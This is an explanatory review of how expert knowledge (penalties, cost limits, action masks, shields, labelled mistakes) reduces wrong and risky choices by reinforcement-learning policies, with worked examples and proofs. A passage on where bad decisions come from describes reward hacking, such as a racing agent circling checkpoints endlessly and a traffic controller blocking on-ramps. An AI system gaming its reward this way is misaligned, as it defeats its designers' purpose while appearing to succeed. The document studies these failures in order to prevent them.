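# Using Expert Knowledge to Reduce Wrong and Risky Decisions by Neural Network Policies

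## How a trained neural network comes to choose wrong or risky actions

A neural network policy is a trained network that takes in numbers describing the current situation and chooses an action, such as how far to turn a wheel, how much of a drug to give, or how hard to run a cooling pump. A policy can score very well on average and still make choices that anyone who knows the field would call blunders. Doctors, engineers and drivers can often recognise these blunders, and researchers have developed several ways to use that knowledge in training. How much it helps depends partly on why the policy makes bad choices.

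### A robot that must reach a target

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained policies for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot common in research. The robot has to cross an arena with obstacles to reach a target, without a map. At each step the policy observes nine numbers, which together are called the state. Seven are laser readings of the distance to the nearest object, taken 30 degrees apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, and the other two give the angle and distance to the target. The policy then picks one of three actions: move forward, turn left or turn right.

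Nobody tells the network which action is right in a given state. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error: the robot acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network towards actions that bring in more of it. The total over time is what matters, because a step with no immediate payoff may lead somewhere better. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the standard formula for this total, the discounted return:

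G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 10.

For the Turtlebot, the reward at each step was

R_t = 3(d_{t−1} − d_t) − 0.001

where d_t is the distance to the target at step t. A move that brings the robot 0.1 units closer earns 0.299, and a turn on the spot loses 0.001. Reaching the target adds 1; hitting an obstacle subtracts 1. Whatever else the designers want from the robot, the training algorithm has only these few terms to go on.

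### Wrong decisions and risky decisions

A wrong decision is an action clearly worse for the task than another available action. In certain positions, some Turtlebot policies alternate endlessly between turning left and right, even though the way is open. This does no damage, but the robot never reaches its destination. Carmel and Katz (2023) point out in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* that Aurora, a controller for internet traffic, wastes performance in much the same way when it sometimes slows its sending rate on a nearly perfect connection.

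A risky decision is an action with an unacceptable chance of serious harm, even if its average result is good. For example, a Turtlebot that cuts corners closely takes shorter paths and uses less energy, and it may finish most runs without a collision. Whether the remaining chance of a collision is acceptable depends on whether the robot might hit a cardboard box or a small child, but the reward formula has no term for this difference.

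An action can be both wrong and risky. For example, driving into an obstacle when the way to the right is free wastes the run and does damage. But reducing risk can also create wrong decisions. Amir and colleagues measured how near an obstacle straight ahead could be before a policy stopped choosing to move forward. Some policies kept a wide margin and took long detours, and too wide a margin can stop the robot from reaching a target beside an obstacle. A remedy that prevents every crash by making the robot too cautious replaces risky decisions with wrong ones, so a fair test has to count both.

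### Where bad decisions come from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the main causes with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. One cause is a reward that omits something people care about. For example, if the designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but there are too many other things the robot could damage to list them all.

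Such omissions can look harmless. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give the example of a traffic controller rewarded for the mean speed of cars, which could raise that mean by blocking the on-ramps of a highway. In a racing game that awards points at checkpoints, an agent learned to circle through them endlessly instead of finishing. Earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose is usually called reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases involve rewards that are too high for particular moves, and that correcting a few of those rewards may be enough to restore good behaviour. If so, an expert who can point out the worst mistakes may help a great deal without rewriting the whole reward.

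The Turtlebot's reward also has a gap, because it contains no term for how closely the robot passes an obstacle. The robot loses nothing by passing very close, while a wider path takes more steps and loses 0.001 on each. More generally, Carmel and Katz point out that a reward captures broad trends and that quite different policies can earn nearly the same total. Chance in training then helps determine which of these policies the designers get.

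Rare situations cause trouble even when the reward is right. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a 2026 survey of *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026)

 and related methods, describes collisions, near-misses and sudden cut-ins as exceedingly sparse in the logs of real driving. A network fitted to such logs has few examples of the moments that matter most, and standard benchmarks often contain too few of them to expose the weakness. In the simulated driving experiments of *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), giving critical moments more weight in the training data sharply reduced collisions and departures from the road. Weights based on the model's own uncertainty, or on how unusual the expert driver's action was, improved basic safety more than criteria that people had written by hand. Expert judgement does not always beat a statistic.

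A small error can also take a policy to a state that no expert would have entered, where it has no example to follow. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026) argues that the training data must include the states that the deployed policy reaches.

Learning by trial and error is itself hazardous, because without outside knowledge an algorithm learns that an action is bad only by trying it. Amodei and colleagues note that a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, begin each training run of their own algorithm with 10,000 random interactions. This is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a hospital ward.

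Further training does not reliably remove a fault. Amir and colleagues saved each of their training runs at five stages and checked whether the robot could get stuck turning in full circles. They counted the instances in which a policy was free of this fault at one stage but had it at a later one. There were 21 with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and 1 with PPO, although all three standard algorithms produced policies with high success rates.

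Finally, conditions change after training. Behaviour that suits an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. The most common change is the move from a simulator to the physical world, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) survey in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Simulators usually treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid and seldom model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and weakens the motors. They tend to leave out wear, and they represent people as simple figures with preset movements. A policy can even score well because of errors in the simulator, and then lose that skill on real hardware. The test for success in a simulator may also be too loose. *Physical AI* describes a simulated robot that gets credit for pushing a part to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed policies should keep learning,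 notes that hardware also ages and goals change after deployment.

### Why a high average hides these failures

A policy can appear safe on average but still fail disastrously in rare runs. Researchers often count unwanted behaviour as a cost, for example one unit for each step spent in a hazard, and require the average cost per episode (one complete run of the task) to stay under a limit. Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which the limit is 25 and a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, yet one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. They therefore also report the average over the worst tenth of episodes, known as conditional value at risk, which is 100 in this example.

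They then tested nine combinations of five standard algorithms and three simulated navigation tasks. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine combinations, the average over all episodes also exceeded the limit, so that average alone would have revealed a problem. The exception was CPO, an algorithm designed to limit average cost, which averaged 19 overall but 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. Most results rest on three or fewer training runs, and all come from simulation. In simulated running tasks, however, several methods kept the worst episodes within the limit without giving up performance.

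The contrast is starker for the Turtlebot policies. Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 policies with a success rate of at least 96% in training and examined them by formal verification, a mathematical check of whether a network obeys a stated property for every input in a given range. For 752 of them, the check found a sensor reading at which the robot would drive into an obstacle although it could have turned away. Across six checks, which also covered endless loops, 778 policies failed at least one. A policy can have a high success rate and still fail verification, because a single bad input, however rare, is enough to fail, while the success rate covers only the runs that took place. The 752 policies can therefore crash, though not necessarily often, and their success rates did not reveal this.

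Other safety measures can also rank policies in different orders. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated a verified safety rate, which is how often a policy's possible actions stay within safety margins when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. RCPO, a method that penalises average cost, had the lowest average cost of the methods compared and a verified safety rate of 97.4%. TD3, trained without any cost limit, had a higher rate of 98.4% but collided in 15% of test runs, compared with 4% for RCPO.

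### What experts know and where it can enter

Domain knowledge is what experts in a field know about good and bad actions, before or apart from the policy's own training. It takes several forms:

- Rules state what to do or avoid, such as "do not move forward when the front laser shows an obstacle within 20 centimetres".
- Labelled mistakes are pairs of a state and an action that an expert has marked as bad. Carmel and Katz use them because an expert can often recognise a mistake without being able to write a formula for it.
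- Demonstrations are records of an expert doing the task.
- Takeovers occur when a human or expert controller seizes control from the policy. They supply a better action and also mark where the policy was going astray.
- Physical models are equations for how a robot, a building or a patient's body responds, which let engineers predict the result of an action before anyone takes it.

This knowledge can enter at different points:

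- In the reward, a penalty takes an amount off whenever the policy does something that experts have marked as bad.
- A cost limit puts a ceiling on the average amount of unwanted behaviour, separate from the reward.
- Permitted actions can be narrowed with a mask, a function that assigns each action in each state a 1 (allowed) or a 0 (forbidden). *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses masks to exclude invalid actions, to prescribe rules of thumb and to enforce actions that are provably best. A shield is a related component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the system carries them out.
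- Training data can include demonstrations and corrections, or give dangerous moments more weight. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, caution that the result depends on the quality of the expert and on which scenarios the training covers.
- Network structure can reflect what experts know about which inputs matter and how they relate. In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (2025), a language model turns advice in ordinary language into such a structure.

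The same knowledge can be applied in more than one place, and some places limit the policy more strictly than others. If the 20-centimetre rule is applied as a penalty, it lowers the reward for getting too close to a wall, but the policy may still choose to do so if the reward is large enough. A mask rules out the close approach entirely, even when the target is 15 centimetres from a wall.

### What each kind of evidence can show

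A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Those assumptions may include a small, fully known set of states or a learner that finds the best possible policy, but a large network trained on a real task may satisfy neither. Without relying on these assumptions, researchers can use a simulator to train the same policy with and without expert knowledge, run each version thousands of times and count the mistakes. This makes it fairly clear what caused a difference, but simulator experiments cannot show how the policy handles situations the simulator leaves out.

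Formal verification can rule out a bad action over a whole range of inputs, which no number of test runs can do. It does not measure how often a dangerous input will occur, and it covers only the property someone thought to write down. It also becomes slow when the property spans many steps. In the Turtlebot study, single-step checks usually finished within seconds, but twelve-step checks usually ran for hours, and 9.6% of all checks hit the twelve-hour time limit.

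Studies with human supervisors include delays, lapses and disagreements that don't occur with a programmed expert, but a short task with a few volunteers reveals little about months of routine supervision. Patient records describe real illness and treatment, but doctors made the decisions in them, so researchers must estimate how a new policy would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation. For a system such as the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient on a different dose. Systems in commercial use face the conditions that matter, including ones their designers failed to foresee, as when Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped school buses. But an operator rarely runs the same system without the expert knowledge for comparison, so even a good safety record doesn't show how much the knowledge contributed to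 it.

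## What can be proved about penalties, cost limits and blocked actions

Experts can express the same advice, such as "avoid icy roads", as a penalty, a cost limit or a shield that blocks actions. These provably have different effects on the best policy, meaning the one a perfect learner would reach. Proofs about the best policy can show that a method cannot remove a certain fault, however long training lasts.

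A delivery vehicle choosing between two routes illustrates the differences. The icy route gives a reward of 10 if the vehicle arrives, but it has a 5% chance of a crash, which gives 0. Its average reward is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. The safe route always gives 8. The icy route has the higher average because a crash only loses the reward of 10. An expert who thinks a crash is far worse than a missed reward would call the icy route a risky decision.

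### Markov decision processes, with and without a cost limit

Proofs about reinforcement learning usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A
- the probability P(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s
- the reward R(s, a, s') for that step
- the discount factor γ

"Markov" means the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. If worn tyres raise the risk of a crash but the state does not include tyre wear, this assumption is false for the real task.

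A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value J_R(π) is its average discounted return, and the best policy has the highest value. In the two-route example, where each trip is a single decision, the best policy always takes the icy route.

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) for unwanted behaviour and a limit d on its average total. The task is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

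where J_C(π) is the average discounted cost. With a cost of 1 for each crash, J_C is the probability of a crash per trip, and a limit of 1% means d = 0.01. The cost can have its own discount factor. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, point out that designers often discount costs less than rewards, and that the best policy may then have to remember earlier steps instead of reacting only to the current state.

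### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Training is slow when rewards are rare, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way to guide the policy. This practice, known as reward shaping, can teach the policy the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

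A simplified version shows why. Each move has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move towards the goal then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the cyclist gains 1 with every round trip and can repeat it for ever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from s to s' is

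F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

If the cyclist's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and γ is 1, a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses 3. These cancel, so the round trip loses 2 overall, as it did without shaping.

The proof that this never changes the best policy adds up the extra rewards over a whole run, from the starting state s₀ to the final state s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

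Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If end states have a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy does not affect the start state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If a run never ends, the potentials only need to be bounded, because γ^T shrinks towards 0.

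Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other extra reward for moving between states can make a worse policy the best one in some MDP. The designer needs to know more about the task to rule this out.

The theorem implies that even a correct expert cannot use shaping to repair a reward whose best policy is unsafe. Suppose an expert gives the crashed state a potential of −100, the vehicle moves from there to an end state with a potential of 0, and the starting potential is also 0. Entering the crashed state adds −100γ. Leaving it one step later adds 100, which discounting reduces to 100γ. The two cancel, so the icy route keeps its lead of 1.5. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that policies keep the same order whether or not the potential is correct. This also protects the training goal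 from a mistaken expert.

The condition on end states is easy to overlook. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) attributes it to later work, not to the original theorem. If a crash ends the run and the crash state keeps its potential of −100, the icy route loses 5 on average when γ is 1, and the safe route becomes best. The expert has then in effect imposed a penalty of 100 per crash, and the theorem no longer applies.

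The Turtlebot reward used by Amir and colleagues shows the same effect. Its progress term, 3(d_{t−1} − d_t), is a difference in potential with Φ = −3d and no discounting. Over a whole run it adds up to three times the net reduction in distance to the target, so the robot cannot collect more by circling. But a collision ends the run without cancelling the reward for progress already made. A robot that starts 2 units from its target and crashes 0.5 units away from it keeps 4.5 for progress and loses only 1 for the collision.

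Potential-based shaping can change the speed of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potentials as its estimates of how good each action is. The expert's knowledge therefore works like a first guess, which experience then corrects. Bahrpeyma notes that the exact equivalence applies to learners that store their estimates in a table and choose actions by comparing them, and may not hold for neural networks.

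A potential that is a good first guess at the value of each state under the best policy speeds up learning. The exact values would leave almost nothing to learn, but nobody knows them in advance. For a grid on which each move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues approximated them by the negative of the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the speed of learning varies with the choice of potential.

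Experts can revise the potential Φ during training, as long as each step uses the value Φ(s) had when the policy left state s and the value Φ(s') had when it reached the next state s'. However, many algorithms store past steps and reuse them, and Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation fails if the program combines an old Φ(s) from storage with a newer Φ(s'). The theorem also describes only the best policy. If the network doesn't reach that policy, shaping may change its final behaviour for better or worse.

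### How large a penalty has to be

An ordinary penalty can change the best policy because no later step cancels it. If the vehicle loses p for every icy trip, the icy route averages 9.5 − p, so the safe route becomes best only when p exceeds 1.5. If the vehicle instead loses q for every crash, the icy route averages 9.5 − 0.05q, so q must exceed 30. A penalty of 20 per crash lowers the icy route's average to 8.5, so the icy route is still best.

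The penalty per crash has to be larger when crashes are rarer. If the chance of a crash is x, the icy route averages 10(1 − x) before any penalty, and the penalty must exceed 2/x − 10, which is 190 for a crash chance of 1% and 1,990 for 0.1%. The learner then has to respond correctly to a very large loss that it almost never encounters. A penalty for each icy trip avoids this problem, since 2 per trip is enough however rare crashes are. But setting that penalty requires the expert to know that icy roads are dangerous, not just that crashes are bad.

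A huge penalty creates a different problem. Suppose that the safe route also has a 0.1% chance of a crash, that it still gives an average reward of 8 before penalties, and that the vehicle can stay in its depot for a reward of 0. Any penalty above 8,000 per crash then makes staying in the depot the best policy, so the vehicle avoids the risk of a crash but delivers nothing.

### Cost limits and the self-adjusting penalty

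A cost limit lets experts say how much harm is acceptable and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm. The standard method combines reward and cost in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost. When λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is the same as training on the reward R − λc, provided that reward and cost share a discount factor.

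For any policy within the limit, the expression in brackets is zero or negative, so L is at least as high as the policy's reward. For each λ, the maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best reward the limit allows. The best λ is the one that gives the lowest bound. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this lowest bound equals the best permitted reward, as long as some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit.

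The two routes make this concrete. Let p be the share of trips on the icy route. The average reward is 8 + 1.5p and the crash rate is 0.05p, so a limit of 1% allows p to be at most 0.2. The best permitted policy takes the icy route on 20% of trips and averages 8.3. The Lagrangian is

L = 8 + 0.01λ + p(1.5 − 0.05λ)

When λ is below 30, L is highest at p = 1 and the bound is 9.5 − 0.04λ, which falls as λ rises. Above 30, L is highest at p = 0 and the bound is 8 + 0.01λ, which rises with λ. The bound is therefore lowest at λ = 30, with a value of 8.3. A penalty of 30 per crash also makes the two routes equally good.

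The algorithm does not need to know this value beforehand. After each round of training, it compares the policy's cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

With η = 100 and λ starting at 0, the policy at first always takes the icy route. Its crash rate exceeds the limit by 4 percentage points, so λ rises by 4 per round until it reaches 32. The policy then switches entirely to the safe route. Its crash rate is 1 percentage point below the limit, so λ falls by 1 per round to 29, provided the policy chooses the safe route when the two routes tie at λ = 30. At 29 the icy route is best again, so λ rises to 33 and the cycle repeats.

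In the long run, the policy takes the icy route in one round out of five, so the average crash rate is exactly 1%. But training never produces a policy that mixes the routes in that proportion. If training stops in a round where λ is 29, the deployed vehicle always takes the icy route and crashes on 5% of its trips.

Even with λ at exactly 30, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the penalised reward does not single out the 20% mixture. Finding the right multiplier is therefore not always enough to solve a constrained problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that, with a zero duality gap, a constrained problem seems fundamentally no harder than an ordinary one except for the need to find the multipliers. The paper's method makes the multiplier part of the state, so a single policy can learn to take the icy route when λ is low and the safe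 one when it is high.

Researchers have recently looked for methods that make the final policy itself converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds a small bonus for random choice, measured by entropy, to the Lagrangian. In the two-route example, a bonus weight of 0.1 makes the 20% mixture the only best policy when the multiplier is about 32.8. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves convergence for another update scheme if the approximation error in round t shrinks in proportion to 1/t².

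All these results rest on idealised assumptions. The zero-gap theorem assumes a choice among all possible policies, but a network can represent only some of them, and training finds only some of those. Corsi and colleagues have made practical changes to the Lagrangian method for training networks. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the theorem can also fail if the cost limit must hold under the worst case of an uncertain model.

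Even a perfectly enforced limit may not match what the expert intended. Over 1,000 trips, the best policy under the 1% limit has about 10 crashes, but it takes the icy route 200 times, with a 5% risk each time. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that a limit on expected cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole run, whereas a car has to keep a safe distance at all times. The average may well suit a fleet operator with a yearly accident budget, but a passenger about to take the icy route is more likely to care about the risk of that trip.

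Lin and colleagues instead pair a regular controller, which keeps running costs low, with an emergency controller, which is designed to keep the system within a set of safe states for as long as possible. If the chance of staying safe for n steps shrinks roughly as Λⁿ, the emergency controller is designed to bring Λ as close to 1 as possible. For repeated trips, Λ is 0.95 on the icy route, 0.99 with the 20% mixture and 1 on the safe route. The corresponding chances of completing 50 trips without a crash are about 8%, 61% and 100%. By this standard, the mixture that satisfied the average limit is clearly worse than the safe route. The theory assumes that some emergency strategy meets the safety requirement, which may not be true on a real road.

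### How a shield is computed

A shield blocks unsafe actions instead of penalizing them, and it must act early enough to prevent violations that would come several steps later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute a shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment. The rule must state that something bad never happens, and they write it in temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always" and "at the next step". The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

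Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second; between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The computation treats control of the tank as a game against an environment that may behave in the worst way the model allows:

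1. Combine the rule and the model, so that each state of the game records the water level and how recently the valve moved.
2. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
3. Also mark a state as lost if the environment can respond in a way that leaves the controller with no action that avoids the lost states. Repeat this until no new states are lost.
4. Allow an action only if it is sure to lead to one of the remaining states, known as the winning region.

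For the tank, this game has 602 states, and the computation takes less than a second. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. At 94, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank to 100. A check covering only the next second would allow the valve to open at 96 litres, because the level could rise to no more than 98 in that time. The valve would then have to stay open while the tank overflowed.

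Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the system never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn that action into a violation. These guarantees don't depend on the network or on how well training has gone, so they apply from the first step of training.

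The guarantee depends on the model and the rule. If the pipe can deliver 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres may cause an overflow. The construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so after a departure the shield may no longer block anything. The system must also start in the winning region, and the shield must receive correct readings. The shield does not protect against hazards that the rule omits, such as water hot enough to scald.

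In the example with two routes, the rule "never crash" blocks the icy route if a crash on it is possible in the model. The vehicle then always takes the safe route and earns 8. The shield would also block the icy route if the chance of a crash were 0.005%, because this type of shield depends only on whether a crash is possible.

### Filtering the choices or overriding them

The system can apply the same set of safe actions before or after the policy chooses. A filter, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a preemptive shield, gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. An override, or post-posed shield, lets the policy choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. In the example of the two routes, a filter would offer only the safe route, while an override would let the policy choose the icy route and then replace it with the safe one.

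In both cases the vehicle earns 8, but the policies may learn different things. With an override, the designer has to decide what the policy should learn from an action it chose but did not carry out. One option is to penalize the blocked action. This teaches the policy to avoid it without a crash, although nothing guarantees that the final policy will no longer choose it.

The other option is to give the blocked choice the reward earned by its replacement. Choosing the icy route then appears to earn 8, the same as the safe route, so training does not teach the policy to prefer either. This does no harm while the override is running, but if an engineer later removes it, the policy may take the icy route on every trip and crash on 5% of them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore state that, under both options, the shield has to stay in place after training.

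An override has the advantage that engineers can add it to a policy trained without one. The policy can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. A filter removes the unsafe actions from the MDP used in training, and any algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary MDP will also find the best policy in this modified one. The same holds for an override if it always chooses replacements by the same rule and the policy can observe the shield's state.

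### Shields that allow a small risk

Almost every trip carries some risk, so a shield that blocks every possible crash might keep the vehicle in its depot. The shield can instead block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If it blocks each trip with a crash chance above 1%, it always blocks the icy route, and the vehicle earns 8. If the 1% limit applies to the average crash chance instead, the vehicle can take the icy route on one trip in five and earns 8.3.

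Even if every action stays below a risk threshold, the total risk can exceed it, because the risks add up. For example, if each leg of a two-leg journey has a 0.8% chance of a crash, both legs pass a 1% test, but the total chance of a crash is about 1.6%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common type of probabilistic shield has the same weakness. This type of shield compares the risk of each action with that of the safest available action, and gives no guarantee for the whole run.

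An ideal shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues do both when the rule allows no risk. But Heck and colleagues also prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task with just five states in which no shield can do both.

An example with road junctions shows how the proof works. A vehicle is equally likely to arrive at junction A or junction B. Each junction has one safe turning and one that always causes a crash, and the limit on crashes is 50%. A policy that takes the bad turning at only one junction crashes half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always crashes. When the vehicle reaches A and chooses the bad turning, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done at B. If the shield blocks the turning, it interferes with a policy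 that would have been safe at B and so was within the limit. If it allows the turning, it must block the bad one at B to enforce the limit, and so it interferes with a policy that takes the bad turning only at B, which is also within the limit.

A shield therefore has to give up something. Heck and colleagues describe three compromises:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible wherever the shield cannot observe it. It never disturbs a safe policy, but it may let an unsafe one through.
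- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the same situations. It keeps every policy within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the same actions as a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk.
- A saturated shield keeps every policy within the limit and could not allow any further policy without breaking it. At the junctions, for example, it could allow the bad turning at A and block the one at B. Such a shield always exists, but there are usually many, and someone has to choose which risks to allow.

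A practical way to approach a saturated shield is to start with one that allows only the safest actions, then go through recorded choices one at a time, adding each to the allowed set if the result still meets the limit. The order matters because adding a useless risk early can leave no room under the limit for a valuable one. The shield may change only between runs, since changing it at every step can let unsafe policies through. The method needs a model with known probabilities and often a large number of recorded choices. Other researchers build shields from models whose probabilities are uncertain.

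These shields apply the limit to a policy's whole mixture of actions. In the two-route example, with a 1% limit, both the optimistic and the pessimistic shield allow a policy that takes the icy route on 20% of trips. If the policy would take it on 25% of trips, they replace the mixture with the safe route alone. To enforce the limit on every trip, one must apply it to the chosen action instead.

ProSh, a method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, does not need a model. It gives the policy a budget for expected future cost, and a second network, called a critic, estimates the lowest cost that can follow each action. If the policy's proposed mixture of actions exceeds the budget, the shield blends in just enough of the safest action to meet it. With a budget of 0.01, a policy that always chooses the icy route ends up taking the safe route on 80% of trips and the icy one on 20%. The result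 is the best policy under the average limit, which a shield that forbids every crash would have excluded.

Without a model, the guarantee depends on the critic. If it estimates the crash chance on the icy route at 2% instead of 5%, the shield lets half of all trips go that way, and the true crash rate is 2.5%. More generally, when the starting budget x₀ is large enough for the safest behaviour, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most

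x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ_c)

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. That may be acceptable when the limit is 10, as in several of their experiments. If the cost is the probability of a crash, it makes the bound meaningless, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their proof that the shield preserves the best permitted reward also covers only environments without chance, so it does not apply to an icy road.

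A softer shield makes risky actions less likely without ruling them out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability of each choice by its estimated chance of being safe, then rescale the results to add to 1. They apply this to longer manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. They prove that the safety estimate for a manoeuvre settles on a single value if every manoeuvre ends within a fixed number of steps. This theorem does not bound the number of accidents.

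The method greatly reduced violations in their simulated city, where some manoeuvres are almost certain to break a rule. It has much less effect on a moderate risk like the icy route. A policy that chooses each route half the time would still take the icy one on 48.7% of trips and crash on 2.4% of all trips. A policy that always takes the icy route would not change, because rescaling returns the probability of its only choice to 100%.

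## Simulator experiments that put expert penalties into the reward

A trained network may never reach the best policy, so finding out whether penalties improve its choices requires experiments. Carmel and Katz have experts label examples to show which actions deserve a penalty.

### From labelled mistakes to a smaller reward

Their method starts from a trained policy with a visible fault:

1. Record the policy at work and label pairs of a state and an action as desirable or undesirable.
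2. Fit a decision tree to the labels. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the action greater than 0?", so it can also judge pairs that nobody has labelled.
3. Read the tree to learn what the mistakes have in common, and correct it if it has picked up the wrong cause.
4. Train the policy again, reducing the reward whenever the tree reports a mistake.
5. Repeat the training with stronger and weaker penalties, and keep the policy that earns the best reward.

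Experts also choose which features the tree can test. For Aurora, the internet traffic controller, these include single readings from the last ten time steps, differences between nearby readings, and averages of two or three readings. For the video game Snake, they include whether two directions match, such as the snake's heading and the direction of the apple. When Carmel and Katz used the Snake features in a tree for traffic lights, the tree needed 20 levels instead of 10. Its accuracy fell only from over 99% to 98%, but it was much harder to read.

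The penalty multiplies or divides the reward r by a factor α between 0 and 1:

r' = αr if r ≥ 0, and r' = r/α if r < 0

With α = 0.1, a reward of 10 shrinks to 1 and a reward of −1 becomes −10. With α = 1, nothing changes.

### Results for Aurora, traffic lights and Snake

Carmel and Katz counted a cut in Aurora's sending rate as a mistake if delay was very low and the ratio of packets sent to packets received had stayed below 1.2 for ten steps.

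The traffic-light policy controls a junction with eight lanes. Its state has 80 yes-or-no values, which record whether cars are in each of ten segments of each lane. The policy chooses which of four combinations of lanes gets a green light. A mistake here means giving green to empty lanes while cars fill the two segments nearest the junction in another lane.

In Snake, the policy steers a growing snake towards apples and must avoid the walls and the snake's own tail. The mistake is turning aside when the snake is already heading for the apple and no obstacle is near.

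| | Aurora | Traffic lights | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled bad | about 11,000 | about 14,000 | about 3,500 |
| Pairs labelled good | about 11,000 | about 82,000 | about 18,000 |
| Values of α tested | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Models trained per value | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in the share of bad actions | about 60% | 89.4% | about 93% |
| Extra training time | up to 38% | about 11% per episode | about 1% |
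| Reward | generally higher | higher | about 1.5% lower |

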